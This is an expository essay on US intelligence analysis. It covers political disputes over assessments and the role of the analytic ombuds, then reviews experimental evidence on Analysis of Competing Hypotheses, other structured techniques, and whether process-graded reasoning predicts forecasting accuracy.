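In ODNI's *New Evidence Uncovers Obama-Directed Creation of False Intelligence Report* (2025), Gabbard made a much graver charge than poor tradecraft, accusing Obama and his officials of a "treasonous conspiracy" to produce an assessment they knew was false. Obama's spokesman called the allegations "ridiculous", the Washington Examiner reported. A missing alternative or an inflated confidence level is evidence of poor analysis, but showing that anyone lied requires separate evidence of intent. Gabbard's release quotes a CIA officer's claim that Brennan, when shown the dossier's flaws, answered "Yes, but doesn't it ring true?" If accurate, the claim is damning about Brennan's judgment, but it suggests that he believed the material.

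Ratcliffe also went further than the review he had ordered. He wrote that Obama-era officials "manipulated intelligence and silenced career professionals". The Japan Times noted that he did not mention that the review had backed the overall assessment. DiResta (2025), in *Retconning 'Russiagate'*, accused him of encouraging people to rewrite history. By contrast, Tennant (2025) reported that House chairman Rick Crawford complained that the CIA review fell "FAR SHORT of the full truth".

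Brennan had told the Senate committee that the dossier had not influenced the judgments. By 2026 he was a target of federal prosecutors. Klasfeld's *John Brennan launches his 'grand conspiracy' counteroffensive* (2026) reported that he sued in July to make the government preserve evidence of what he expected to be a "vindictive prosecution". In September, ABC News' *Ex-CIA Director John Brennan issued subpoena in Trump "grand conspiracy" investigation* (2026) reported that a Florida grand jury had since subpoenaed him in an investigation of whether former officials had conspired against Trump. He was due to appear on 15 October. Deese's *John Brennan likely to face prosecution in two cases* (2026) reported that his lawyers expected charges in two investigations.

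### The analytic ombuds

Both the House majority and the CIA's reviewers invoked ICD 203's rule that analysis must be independent of political considerations. Compliance with this rule is hard to grade from a report alone, because an analyst who bends a conclusion to please a president can still describe the sources well. Violations can also come to light through the analytic ombuds, whom analysts can approach in confidence.

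Under ODNI's directive, the ombuds can counsel analysts, arbitrate, make recommendations and open inquiries. Analysts outside ODNI must first complain within their own agency, unless they think this would expose them. The directive gives the ombuds no power to change or withdraw a report. ICD 203 still includes the role, and the ombuds may not hold any other post in ODNI. But the ombuds reports to one of the Director's deputies, which is awkward if the complaint concerns the Director's staff.

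In January 2021 Barry Zulauf, then the ombuds, told the Senate committee about his inquiry into analysis of the 2020 election. He said that analysts of China and Russia were using "influence" and "interference" in different ways. Some China analysts were reluctant to describe Chinese actions as interference because they disliked the Trump administration's policies. Russia analysts complained that managers held back their work because it was unwelcome to readers. The ombuds had found political pressure from both analysts and managers, which a grader would have struggled to detect in the reports.

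### The Venezuela memorandum

A dispute in 2025 is better documented. In March, Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law from 1798, to deport alleged members of the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua. He claimed in his proclamation that the gang was acting at the direction of Nicolás Maduro's government. The National Intelligence Council contradicted this in a memorandum of 7 April, judging that Maduro's government probably had no policy of cooperating with the gang and was not directing its operations in the United States. FBI analysts agreed but thought some Venezuelan officials had helped gang members migrate.

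Before the council finished the memorandum, Joe Kent, Gabbard's acting chief of staff, asked for rewriting and more analysis "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS", according to emails reported by The New York Times. The final version kept the main conclusion. In May, soon after the memorandum's release to the public, Gabbard dismissed the council's acting chair, Michael Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof.

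Gabbard's office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence, and officials said whistleblowers had accused Collins of political bias. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House committee, said that without evidence to justify the dismissals, analysts could only conclude that their jobs depended on agreeing with the president.

Judging by the wording of the emails, the critics have the better case against Kent. He was entitled to ask for more analysis, and ICD 203 encourages analysts to reconsider their judgments, but protecting the president from a document is not a legitimate reason to rewrite it. The accusation against Collins is harder to assess because officials did not publish the evidence for it. The memorandum kept its conclusion and the FBI's partial dissent, so a grader might have given it good marks without learning that anyone had tried to change it.

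## Structured techniques and whether they improve judgment

The Senate committee that reviewed the 2017 assessment of Russian interference noted that the analysts had not formally tested competing hypotheses. Such a test is a structured analytic technique, a step-by-step procedure meant to make an analyst's reasoning explicit and reduce bias. The tradecraft standards describe what a good report contains, and the techniques are supposed to help analysts write one.

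*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017) divides the techniques into three families, following a 2009 US government primer. Diagnostic techniques lay out evidence and assumptions for inspection. In a key assumptions check, for example, analysts list what they take for granted and ask what would follow if each one were wrong. Contrarian techniques challenge the current view, as when a devil's advocate argues against it or two teams argue for rival conclusions. Imaginative techniques, such as structured brainstorming and alternative scenarios, help analysts think of possibilities they would otherwise miss.

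Structured techniques are meant mainly to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to play down the rest. They are also meant to counter anchoring (staying too close to a first impression), groupthink, and mirror imaging (assuming that a foreign leader will act as one's own leaders would).

### How the techniques became official

Until the early 2000s, these techniques were optional. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, write that the 2004 Act made them mandatory, but the Act calls for alternative and red-team analysis without prescribing any particular technique. ICD 203 directs analysts to use reasoning techniques that reveal and reduce bias, but it also lets them choose which ones. Still, many of the techniques are meant to produce the alternatives that its fourth tradecraft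 standard rewards, so agencies had a good reason to teach them.

By 2014 the Defense Intelligence Agency was training all its new analysts in four of the techniques, and Marine Corps intelligence had worked with RAND, a research organisation, on a set of 28 for the battlefield. But when Coulthart surveyed 80 analysts at one US agency for *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, he found that one in three never used the techniques. Analysts who had been trained in them or thought them valuable used them more. Time pressure made no detectable difference, although almost everyone Artner and colleagues interviewed said that many analysts find the techniques too slow.

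### The eight steps of ACH

The best-known technique is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), devised by Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran. He described it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a book drawn from articles he wrote for the agency between 1978 and 1986. Heuer thought that most analysts pick the answer they suspect is right and then check whether the evidence fits it. The evidence often fits, but it may fit other answers equally well.

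Heuer's chapter on the technique sets out eight steps. Here they are applied to the bridging vehicles that Torva sent to its base at Kelm, near the border with Osmia:

1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably in a group whose members think differently. Torva may be preparing an exercise, preparing an attack, or bluffing to frighten Osmia. Analysts should keep a hypothesis that merely lacks evidence, since a competent deceiver leaves little.
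2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each hypothesis, including assumptions and anything that ought to be visible but isn't. The missing ammunition at Kelm belongs here.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item at a time and rate how consistent it is with each hypothesis.
4. Refine the matrix. Reword the hypotheses if necessary, and move any evidence that fits all of them equally well to a separate list.
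5. Work down each column and try to disprove the hypothesis. The one with the least evidence against it is probably the most likely.
6. Ask how the conclusion would change if a few critical items were wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the losers.
8. Name future events that would show the situation taking a different course.

Heuer let analysts fill in the matrix with pluses and minuses. Later versions use a scale from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent) and add up only the negative ratings:

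| Evidence | Exercise | Attack | Bluff |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 40 bridging vehicles at Kelm | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Engineers recalled from leave | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Similar equipment came for exercises in 2019 and 2022 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Clerk reports no extra ammunition | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| No public threats from Torva | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| **Sum of negative ratings** | **0** | **−2** | **−2** |

The first two rows drop out at step 4. The vehicles caused the alarm, but they don't help an analyst choose among these three explanations. Heuer compares such evidence to a fever, from which a doctor can tell that a patient is ill but not what the illness is. An exercise comes out as the most likely explanation.

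At step 6 the analyst should closely examine the clerk's reliability. If the clerk is lying or mistaken, nothing in the matrix counts against an attack, and the attack hypothesis ties with the exercise hypothesis. An official deciding whether to move the US trainers would want to know that.

The tie is odd, though, because the earlier exercises are still a reason to expect another one, whatever the clerk says. They don't count toward the score because their rating is positive.

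### What the scoring rule throws away

Mandel and colleagues give an example in which this matters more. Five items of evidence bear on hypotheses A and B. Four fit A very well, and one counts strongly against it. The same items provide little information about B, though one counts weakly against it. The last column of the table adds illustrative likelihood ratios, which are not from the paper. A ratio of 4 means that the item is four times as probable if A is true as if B is true.

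| Item | Rating for A | Rating for B | Likelihood ratio, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | −2 | −1 | 1/2 |
| **Sum of negative ratings** | **−2** | **−1** | |

ACH prefers B, because −1 is less damaging than −2. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the opposite answer:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × product of the likelihood ratios

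If A and B started out equally likely, the odds are 1 × 4 × 4 × 2 × 4 × 1/2 = 64 to 1 in favour of A, a probability of about 98 per cent.

For B to end up more probable than A, the fifth item would have to be more than 128 times as probable under B as under A. Evidence is sometimes that strong. Suppose A is the hypothesis that a certain general gave an order in person. If reliable video shows the general in another country that day, A should be rejected however much other evidence supports it. Heuer was thinking of cases like this when he wrote that a single inconsistent item may be enough to reject a hypothesis. Mandel and colleagues suspect that he misapplied the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientists can refute universal claims but never prove them. For example, one black swan refutes "all swans are white". But intelligence questions are mostly about particular events, and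 the evidence against a hypothesis is rarely so decisive.

The Bayesian calculation also has a weakness, because multiplying the ratios is valid only if the items are independent of one another given a hypothesis. If items 1 to 4 all came from one source, they might together be worth a single ratio of 4, and A's lead would shrink to 2 to 1. ACH has no rule for this problem either. In an experiment reported in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020), ACH users tended to rate two perfectly correlated clues as separate evidence. They did this even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious.

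Analysts who agree about the evidence can also get different results because they use the scale differently. Suppose three analysts all think that five items count weakly against A, and three items count somewhat more strongly against B. They all score A at −5. One of them gives −2 freely and scores B at −6, so A wins. Another gives −2 for two of the items and −1 for the third, which makes a tie. The last is reluctant to give −2 at all and scores B at −3, so B wins. (Mandel and colleagues, who devised the example, accidentally reverse the first and last results, but their point stands.)

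Heuer called the count of minuses "only a rough ranking" and warned that the matrix should not dictate the conclusion. He said analysts who disagree with the matrix should find the factor they left out and add it. He also suggested replacing each rating with the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis were true. Bayes' rule uses these probabilities, so an analyst who did this could avoid the mistake in the example. But analysts now learn to add up the minuses, and the usual software does it for them.

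### Fifty analysts and four tribes

The US government wrote in the 2009 primer that ACH had "proved to be a highly effective technique" for handling large amounts of data, but cited no evidence. Mandel and colleagues tested it on 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months' experience. Half of them, chosen at random, learned ACH in a half-day session and had to follow its eight steps. The other half could work as they liked and learned ACH only after the experiment.

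The analysts read about a man captured in an invented region with four tribes. The Acanda make up 5 per cent of the population, the Bango 20, the Conda 30 and the Dengo 45. The analysts learned how common twelve features are in each tribe and which of those features the man has. For example, he is under 40, like 90 per cent of the Conda and Dengo but only 10 per cent of the other two tribes. He has taken a truth serum, so the analysts did not have to consider deception. They then gave the probability that he belonged to each tribe.

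If the features are independent within each tribe, Bayes' rule gives 46 per cent for the Conda, 31 for the Dengo, 15 for the Bango and 8 for the Acanda. Someone who handled all twelve features correctly but forgot the population shares would put the Acanda first, at about 36 per cent, although they are the least likely of the four.

Analysts' probabilities differed from the correct ones by an average of 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without it. Random numbers would have differed by 33. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and with 25 people in each, the experiment had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a true difference of that size, so it does not prove that ACH does harm. But the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from ACH being 2 points better to 11 points worse, which makes a large benefit unlikely.

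ACH is mainly a way of ranking hypotheses, so a test of exact probabilities could be unfair to it. The researchers therefore also compared each analyst's ranking of the tribes with the correct one. The average correlation was 0.29 with ACH and 0.24 without it. Both correlations are weak, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

Analysts who used ACH were much better at judging how useful each clue was. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with a measure of how much each clue improves the chance of picking the right tribe, compared with 0.17 for analysts who did not use ACH. This did not lead to better answers. In the control group, people who rated the clues well also tended to give more accurate probabilities, but in the ACH group there was almost no connection. The researchers suggest that working across the rows of the matrix makes analysts think carefully about each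 clue, but that they then lose the benefit by applying a crude scoring rule. The researchers did not predict this result and want it replicated.

### What the analysts did with the technique

In *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) studied the written work of the same 50 analysts. Both papers report the same experiment, so the second does not independently confirm the first, but it helps explain the result. The totals in the control column vary because the researchers could not classify every analyst's work.

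| | ACH group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Listed all twelve clues | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered which clues were most diagnostic | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Tested how sensitive the conclusion was | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

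A grader using the tradecraft standards would probably prefer the ACH group's work, which was more complete and more often included a check on the conclusion. But only three of its members used the population shares, and ACH has no step for including them. Analysts can't mark a prior probability as consistent or inconsistent the way they mark an item of evidence, so it is easy to leave out of the matrix. Nine of the 25 ACH users also did not draw the conclusion that their own working supported.

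The ACH users mostly ignored the scoring rule, too. Only five relied solely on inconsistent evidence, as they had been taught, while 19 combined the evidence for and against. Combining the evidence was probably wise, given the example of A and B, but the experiment therefore tested ACH as analysts use it after half a day's training, not as Heuer or his successors designed it.

The control group showed little of the bias that Heuer wrote to correct. Without any instruction, 16 of the 25 drew a matrix, and only four relied solely on supporting evidence. Researchers later found something similar among 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets, using problems that revealed which evidence each person used. About two-thirds weighed the evidence on both sides, 19 per cent used only supporting evidence and 15 per cent used only contrary evidence. Those who weighed both sides were the most likely to change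 their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed. If most analysts already weigh both sides, a technique against confirmation bias has little to correct. But these problems were tidy and nobody had a stake in the answer, and confirmation bias may be worse among people who have defended a view for years.

### Correcting and averaging the answers

The captured man belongs to exactly one tribe, so the four probabilities should add up to 100 per cent. Their sum averaged 154 per cent in the control group and 177 per cent in the ACH group. People often make this mistake when they judge several possibilities one at a time, because each seems plausible by itself.

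When an analyst's probabilities don't add up to 100 per cent, someone who knows nothing about the subject can correct them afterwards. Suppose an analyst gives 20, 30, 40 and 30 per cent, which add up to 120. Taking 5 points off each gives 15, 25, 35 and 25, the nearest set of numbers that adds up to 100. Mandel and colleagues corrected every analyst's answers in this way, and the average error fell from 0.23 to 0.15. Dividing each number by the total worked slightly better, with an error of 0.13. After the correction, the difference between the ACH and control groups almost disappeared, so most of the ACH group's extra error came from totals that were too high.

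The researchers then averaged the corrected answers of all 50 analysts. The error of this average was 0.09, 61 per cent lower than the original 0.23. Most of the benefit came from averaging the first three analysts.

Averaging random numbers in the same way reduced the error by a similar amount, so the figure of 61 per cent is less impressive than it looks. The average of many random answers approaches 25 per cent for each tribe, and a guess of 25 per cent for each has an error of only about 0.13 on this problem. Someone who ignored all twelve clues and repeated the population shares would have had an error of about 0.10, which is lower than a typical analyst's even after the correction and almost as low as the error of the average of all 50.

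There is better evidence that averaging draws on what the analysts know. The ranking of the tribes became steadily more accurate as the researchers combined more analysts' answers, whereas combining more random answers did not improve it. An agency could easily use both methods by asking three analysts for separate probabilities, correcting any that do not add up, and averaging them. The gain would depend on the problem, and this experiment included only one.

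### Other trials of ACH

The earliest trial to use a long, messy case took place at MITRE, a US research organisation. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) asked 24 employees to investigate the 1989 explosion on the battleship USS Iowa. (The study appeared in a journal in 2008 with Paul Lehner as first author, so it is usually cited under his name.) The three hypotheses were that a crewman had rammed the powder bags in too hard, that friction had caused a spark, or that the gun captain had planted a device. Participants received 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds. The researchers ordered the evidence so that the ramming and sabotage theories looked best at first, but friction had the least evidence against it by the end.

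Participants gave more weight to evidence that supported their current view, although they did not mistake contrary evidence for support. ACH reduced this bias, but only among participants who had never worked as analysts. According to Dhami and colleagues, this was partly because the experienced participants were already less biased. ACH did not seem to make participants more willing to switch hypotheses. The study divided 24 people by technique and experience, so each comparison involves very few people. Some of the control group may also have already known ACH.

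An experiment by Robert Folker, published in 2000, also had mixed results. Military analysts who tested hypotheses in a structured way were much more likely to solve one problem but did little better on another.

Later researchers used larger samples or more realistic evidence. Karvetski and Mandel report that Martha Whitesmith's 2019 experiment, which used an intelligence scenario, found no effect of ACH on confirmation bias or on people's tendency to be swayed by the order of evidence. They also describe a 2020 experiment they ran with Daniel Irwin, in which people playing analysts gave probabilities before and after using ACH. Their answers became less coherent, meaning that they broke the rules of probability more often, and were no more accurate than a control group's. Averages of several people's answers were more accurate before ACH than after it, and the gap grew with the size of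 the group. ACH may lead people to make the same errors, which averaging cannot remove.

One objection to the four-tribe experiment is that real analysts never get such precise evidence. Karvetski and Mandel partly addressed this in a 2020 experiment. They recruited 227 Canadian graduates online and asked them whether suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. The evidence came as phrases like "highly likely" and as the letter and number codes that agencies use to rate informants. Participants first said what probability each phrase or code meant to them, so the researchers could work out what each person should conclude.

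People who used analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) did no better than the control group on any of several tests. Both groups gave different answers to cases that differed only in surface details, and both changed their minds too little in response to evidence. ACH users also treated uninformative evidence as if it favoured whichever hypothesis it mentioned. For example, a source's estimate of a 50 per cent chance that the suspect is a gang member supports neither side, but people tended to rate it as more consistent with gang membership. The tests measured whether people's judgments were consistent with their own interpretation of the evidence, not whether those judgments were correct. The participants were also not analysts.

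Wilcox and Mandel (2024), in *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique*, found seven articles describing six experiments. They conclude that ACH as a whole does little or nothing to improve judgment and may harm it, although parts of it might help. They advise agencies not to make it compulsory. David Mandel helped run three of the experiments described above, so the review partly assesses Mandel's own work. The trials without Mandel do not contradict its conclusions, since at best they found benefits for some people or some problems.

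These trials provide little evidence about step 1, which may be the most important, because the researchers supplied the hypotheses (the four tribes, the three causes of the explosion and the two kinds of graffiti artist). In real cases, analysts often fail because nobody thought of the right hypothesis. Dhami and colleagues mention two small studies that counted the hypotheses people generated. ACH users did not consistently produce more than users of two other techniques, but the samples consisted of 27 junior engineers with no experience of analysis.

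### What is known about the other techniques

Coulthart reached a more favourable verdict after reviewing twelve core techniques using a random sample from more than 2,000 studies. Coulthart found moderate to strong evidence for three of them: ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy. Mandel and colleagues call the conclusion about ACH unwarranted because the studies behind it were small, often lacked proper control groups and rarely measured accuracy. Most of the better trials were done later.

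Coulthart found that weighing evidence seemed to matter more than looking for evidence that disproves a hypothesis, which also counts against ACH's scoring rule. Coulthart's other findings were that conflict tends to improve analysis and that working face to face reduces creativity. An experiment with 21 graduate students supported the findings on weighing evidence and on face-to-face work. If working face to face does reduce creativity, people who brainstorm should write down their ideas separately before they meet.

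The evidence on devil's advocacy is mixed too. Artner and colleagues cite academic studies in which it did not necessarily lead people to re-examine their assumptions, and sometimes made them more confident in the view being challenged. People may find it easier to dismiss a colleague who is only playing a part than one who really disagrees, as the National Security Agency's analysts did over Putin's motives.

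Artner and colleagues also cite two experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which developing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. Heuer and Randolph Pherson, who wrote a standard handbook of the techniques, reply that agencies use scenarios to prepare officials for several possible futures, not to predict. Their reply is fair if a report includes scenarios alongside a forecast. But analysts who spend a week on a vivid story about a coup may afterwards overestimate the probability of a coup, even if the story was not meant as a prediction.

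Artner and colleagues' pilot study for RAND is unusual because it examined 63 real intelligence reports. Only 18 visibly used a structured technique, most often alternative scenarios. These 18 covered a wider range of outcomes than the others, most of which were based on the assumption that current trends would continue. They also did clearly better on ICD 203's standard on alternatives, and better by a smaller margin on logic and on separating assumptions from judgments. Few reports in either group consistently described the quality of their sources.

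Part of this result was almost guaranteed, because a report built around three scenarios necessarily contains alternatives. Artner and colleagues also knew which reports used the techniques, and the analysts who chose to use them may have been more careful or had more time. The study did not examine accuracy. The researchers meant it only to show how a larger review might work, and they judged many reports without structured techniques to be excellent.

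Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues argue more generally that a remedy for one bias can cause the opposite one. Heuer wrote that people who use ACH commonly become less confident of what they thought they knew, and he counted this as a benefit. It would benefit an overconfident analyst, but Mandel and Alan Barnes found in 2014 that intelligence analysts' strategic forecasts were underconfident. If events to which analysts give a 70 per cent chance actually happen 85 per cent of the time, a technique that lowers the estimate to 60 per cent makes it less accurate.

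Chang and colleagues also object that many of the techniques have several steps of doubtful reliability. In ACH, analysts must choose the hypotheses, divide up the evidence, rate every cell of the matrix and decide what to delete, and two analysts can differ at each step. A group led by Jennifer Stromer-Galley has developed a looser alternative, a web application that keeps some elements of ACH but has no matrix and lets analysts count supporting evidence. Counting that evidence avoids the mistake in the example of A and B.

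### The practitioners' defence

Supporters of the techniques can accept much of this and still want analysts to use them, partly because they make reasoning transparent. Heuer valued the matrix as an audit trail that shows what the analyst considered and lets people who disagree find the cell in dispute. In 2016, a matrix on Putin's motives would have needed a column for each rival explanation and rows for the contrary reports. Analysts could still have left these out, but a reviewer with the matrix would have found the gap in minutes rather than years.

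Another argument for the techniques is that they help analysts think of things they would otherwise miss. In one report that Artner and colleagues read, analysts identified four assumptions behind a widely shared judgment and asked what would follow if each was wrong. Artner and colleagues compare intelligence analysts to football scouts, who help a coach prepare for an opponent rather than predict the score. On this view, a technique that does not improve forecasts can still be worth using if it leaves officials better prepared.

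Supporters also stress teamwork. Analysts mostly use the techniques in groups, whereas the experiments mostly tested people working alone. One small study tested nine teams of three students using a shared version of ACH. Every team showed confirmation bias, and the bias was stronger in teams whose members started with similar beliefs. This suggests that who is on the team matters, but the study cannot show whether ACH helped, because every team used it.

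Structured techniques take time that analysts could spend checking sources, and the analysts in the control group did at least as well without ACH. Both points count against a weaker defence that Mandel and colleagues have often heard from tradecraft professionals, that there is nothing to lose by using the techniques. Instead of using a technique or leaving analysts alone, an agency could correct and average their estimates.

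Researchers could test each part of the practitioners' defence. To test transparency, they could plant an error in a report, give some reviewers the matrix and others only the text, and see which group finds the error sooner. To test insight, they could take old cases in which the true explanation surprised everyone, remove the names, and count how many teams think of that explanation with and without a technique. Artner and colleagues suggest using questions that analysts could not answer but that later evidence settled, such as the properties of a secret weapon that a foreign army then used in battle.

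They also suggest comparing the scores that ODNI's graders give to reports with and without the techniques. That would take little effort, but it could not show that a technique caused a better score, and it would not measure accuracy. A controlled experiment would be more informative. Researchers could randomly assign teams to use ACH, to work for the same amount of time however they liked, or to have their members give separate estimates that are then averaged. The questions should have answers that will later be known, and the scorers should not know which method each team used.

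Such an experiment would need more people than the earlier ones. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the difference in accuracy between the two British groups, researchers would need about 78 people in each group, and more if they counted each team as one observation. An agency that regularly trains new analysts could reach that number over several courses by teaching half of each course the technique only after the test. The British organisation did this once, but it then changed its training programme, and the researchers had to stop at 50 participants.

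## Whether well-graded reasoning is more accurate

*Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) proposed a test of the agencies' assumption that good reasoning produces accurate judgments. If the assumption is right, analysts whose supervisors rate their reasoning highly should go on to make more accurate judgments than their colleagues. The agencies already have the ratings, so they would only need to score the judgments. Tetlock and Mellers cautioned that a supervisor may admire an analyst's reasoning because the two agree. Such ratings would predict accuracy only as well as the supervisor's own opinions do.

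Fifteen years later, nobody appears to have published a study that compares ICD 203 scores with the accuracy of the judgments in the same reports. The evidence on whether well-graded reasoning is more accurate is therefore indirect, and comes mostly from forecasting tournaments and laboratory experiments.

### What rising scores measure

In *From Mandate to Results* (2024), Thomas Fingar explains how ODNI used its early reviews. It combined all the agencies' results into one report for Congress, to prevent unhelpful comparisons, and sent each agency its own results with an offer of help. It also surveyed readers every year. Fingar, who saw improvement in data covering thousands of products, thinks analysis became better and more useful. He recalls President George W. Bush telling him that he had restored Bush's confidence in it.

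The president's praise shows that an important reader was happier, but it doesn't show whether more of the analysts' forecasts came true. Fingar was more cautious in an earlier essay, *Analysis in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2011), where he called his judgments about how well ODNI's approach was working "largely subjective and impressionistic".

He also writes that most of the new requirements repackaged methods that analysts already used, "consciously or not". If so, scores could rise because analysts began writing down reasoning they would have done anyway. Two analysts might have the same doubts about the Torvan clerk and both put the chance of an attack at 10 per cent. The one who explains those doubts will get the better grade and give the reader more to check, but the two forecasts are equally accurate.

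A fall in the number of embarrassing surprises would not prove much either. Suppose an agency watches 100 countries, 20 of which will have a coup. It warns of 14 of the coups and raises false alarms about 13 of the other 80 countries. After Congress complains about the six it missed, the agency warns more readily, and it now catches 19 coups but raises 40 false alarms. In the standard model of signal detection theory, both records reflect about the same ability to tell a shaky government from a stable one. The agency has only lowered the amount of evidence it requires before it warns of a coup.

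Tetlock and Mellers think agencies often respond to blame in this way, then reverse course when critics complain about false alarms. To show that its analysts had become more skilful, an agency would have to predict more coups without raising more false alarms, and it can't know whether it has done so unless it keeps a record of both.

### Judging forecasters on process or results

The largest relevant experiment compared people judged on how they reasoned with people judged on their results (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017, *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*). It took place in the last year of the Good Judgment Project's tournament, with 1,850 volunteers. All of them first took a 90-minute course in a set of guidelines called CHAMPS KNOW, which taught them, for example, to look up how often similar events had happened before, to review their past mistakes, and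 to work out who held power in a country and what those people wanted.

The researchers then divided the volunteers at random into three groups. They told the outcome group that only accuracy would count. They told the process group that only the quality of their reasoning would count, so that bad luck on a question could not hurt their scores. Accuracy and reasoning counted equally in the hybrid group's scores. About a third of each group worked alone and the rest in teams. From August 2014 to June 2015, the volunteers could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether Russia would annex more Ukrainian territory before January 2015, and change their probabilities at any time.

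The process score ran from 0 to 100. Half of it came from four kinds of behaviour:

- how many forecasts a person made per question, including updates;
- how many links they put in each written explanation;
- how often they clicked on relevant news stories;
- how many of their comments they marked as "key".

The researchers chose these behaviours because they had correlated with accuracy in the tournament's first three years. Forecasters knew roughly how the score worked but not which behaviours counted, so the score was harder to inflate.

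The other half came from people who rated the key comments from 1 to 5, considering how useful each was for their own forecasts and how well it applied the guidelines. These raters had taken the same course as the writers, were not competing with them, and did not see their names or forecasts. An average of about eleven people rated each comment, far more than ODNI uses for a report. There was also evidence to support the scoring system, whereas ODNI has published nothing comparable for its nine standards.

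The table shows how accurate each group was, by Brier score, when the researchers averaged its members' forecasts. Lower is better, and scores run from 0 to 2 because they add the squared errors for "yes" and "no". Someone who always says 50 per cent gets 0.5.

| Group | Brier score of the average forecast |
|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 |
| Hybrid | 0.297 |
| Process | 0.330 |
| Outcome, without the course | 0.269 |
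| Separate website: outcome | 0.282 |
| Separate website: no accountability | 0.411 |

The process group's score was 19 per cent worse than the outcome group's, and the difference is very unlikely to be chance. The gap between individual forecasters in the two groups was smaller, with those in the process group scoring 0.018 points worse. That difference was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the researchers used the plain distance between forecast and outcome instead of its square. Individuals in the two groups did about equally well on early questions, but those in the outcome group did better on later ones. Individuals in the hybrid group were about as accurate as those in the outcome group throughout.

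Chang and colleagues think that guidelines protect beginners from common mistakes, but that people held accountable for results keep trying new methods and learn which ones work. Another possible explanation is that the outcome group had better feedback. Its members received an accuracy score whenever one of their questions closed, about three times a month. Members of the process group learned the outcomes but did not get their Brier scores until the season was over. If so, the experiment shows the value of telling people how accurate they are, and process grades did harm only by replacing that information. Either explanation suggests that analysts who get process grades but no accuracy scores will be less accurate than they could be.

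The process group may also have received a confusing message. *Supplementary Examples and Analyses*, which accompanies the paper, reproduces a letter that tells the group's members they would be judged "on the accuracy of your forecasts (outcome)", then explains how the researchers would score their process. This could be a copying error. If the members did receive this wording, some probably aimed for accuracy, which would make the measured difference too small.

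### The comparison with no accountability

The largest gap in the table, between 0.282 and 0.411, is also the least trustworthy. It comes from a separate website, whose users had mostly heard of the tournament through the media. Users in the no-accountability group had no course and no feedback, so they may have lost interest. According to the paper's methods section, users were randomly assigned to the website's two conditions, but according to its results section, assignment to this group, the control condition, was not random.

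The researchers estimate from this gap that outcome accountability improves accuracy about twice as much as process accountability. That estimate is only as reliable as the control group, but the comparison between the three main groups doesn't depend on the control group.

The course probably does not explain the gap, because an outcome group that skipped it scored 0.269, slightly better than the outcome group that took it. This result somewhat weakens the case for the guidelines. Earlier trials had found that similar courses made forecasters more accurate, but here the course made no detectable difference to the group's average forecast. Averaging cancels many individual errors, so it may have hidden some benefit to individuals.

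### Whether good explanations come from good forecasters

The experiment tested the effect of an incentive, which is a different matter from predictive validity. People might forecast worse when they are chasing process scores even if those with the highest scores are the most accurate. The supplement provides some evidence on this, from 105,216 ratings of 9,812 comments. Forecasters whose comments received higher ratings were more accurate, with a correlation of −0.27 between ratings and Brier scores. (It is negative because a low Brier score is good.)

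The link is real but modest. If both measures roughly follow a bell curve, the better-rated of two randomly chosen forecasters is also the more accurate about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Such ratings could help an agency choose among hundreds of job applicants, but they aren't reliable enough for a president to decide which of two analysts to believe.

Forecasters who reported applying more of the guidelines were more accurate, and the relationship was about equally strong in all three groups. But guideline use, teamwork and type of accountability together explained only 5 per cent of the variation in accuracy.

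The process and hybrid groups received higher ratings than the outcome group, mainly because they wrote longer comments and applied more of the guidelines. Once the researchers controlled for these differences, the type of accountability made no significant difference to ratings. Across all participants, higher ratings went with better forecasts, but the process group made worse forecasts than the outcome group despite its higher ratings.

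Skilled forecasters may write thorough explanations because they have thought hard about the question, but other people can learn to do so without thinking any harder. Agencies should expect the same problem. Even if a study found that well-graded reports had been more accurate, pressing analysts to raise their grades might produce longer reports with the same accuracy.

Karvetski and colleagues (2022), in *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?*, used software to look for signs of skill in forecasters' written explanations from several tournaments. The best forecasters more often compared the event with a class of similar events, and more often weighed conflicting views and tried to reconcile them. Training and teamwork, which improve accuracy, made other forecasters' explanations more like theirs in these ways.

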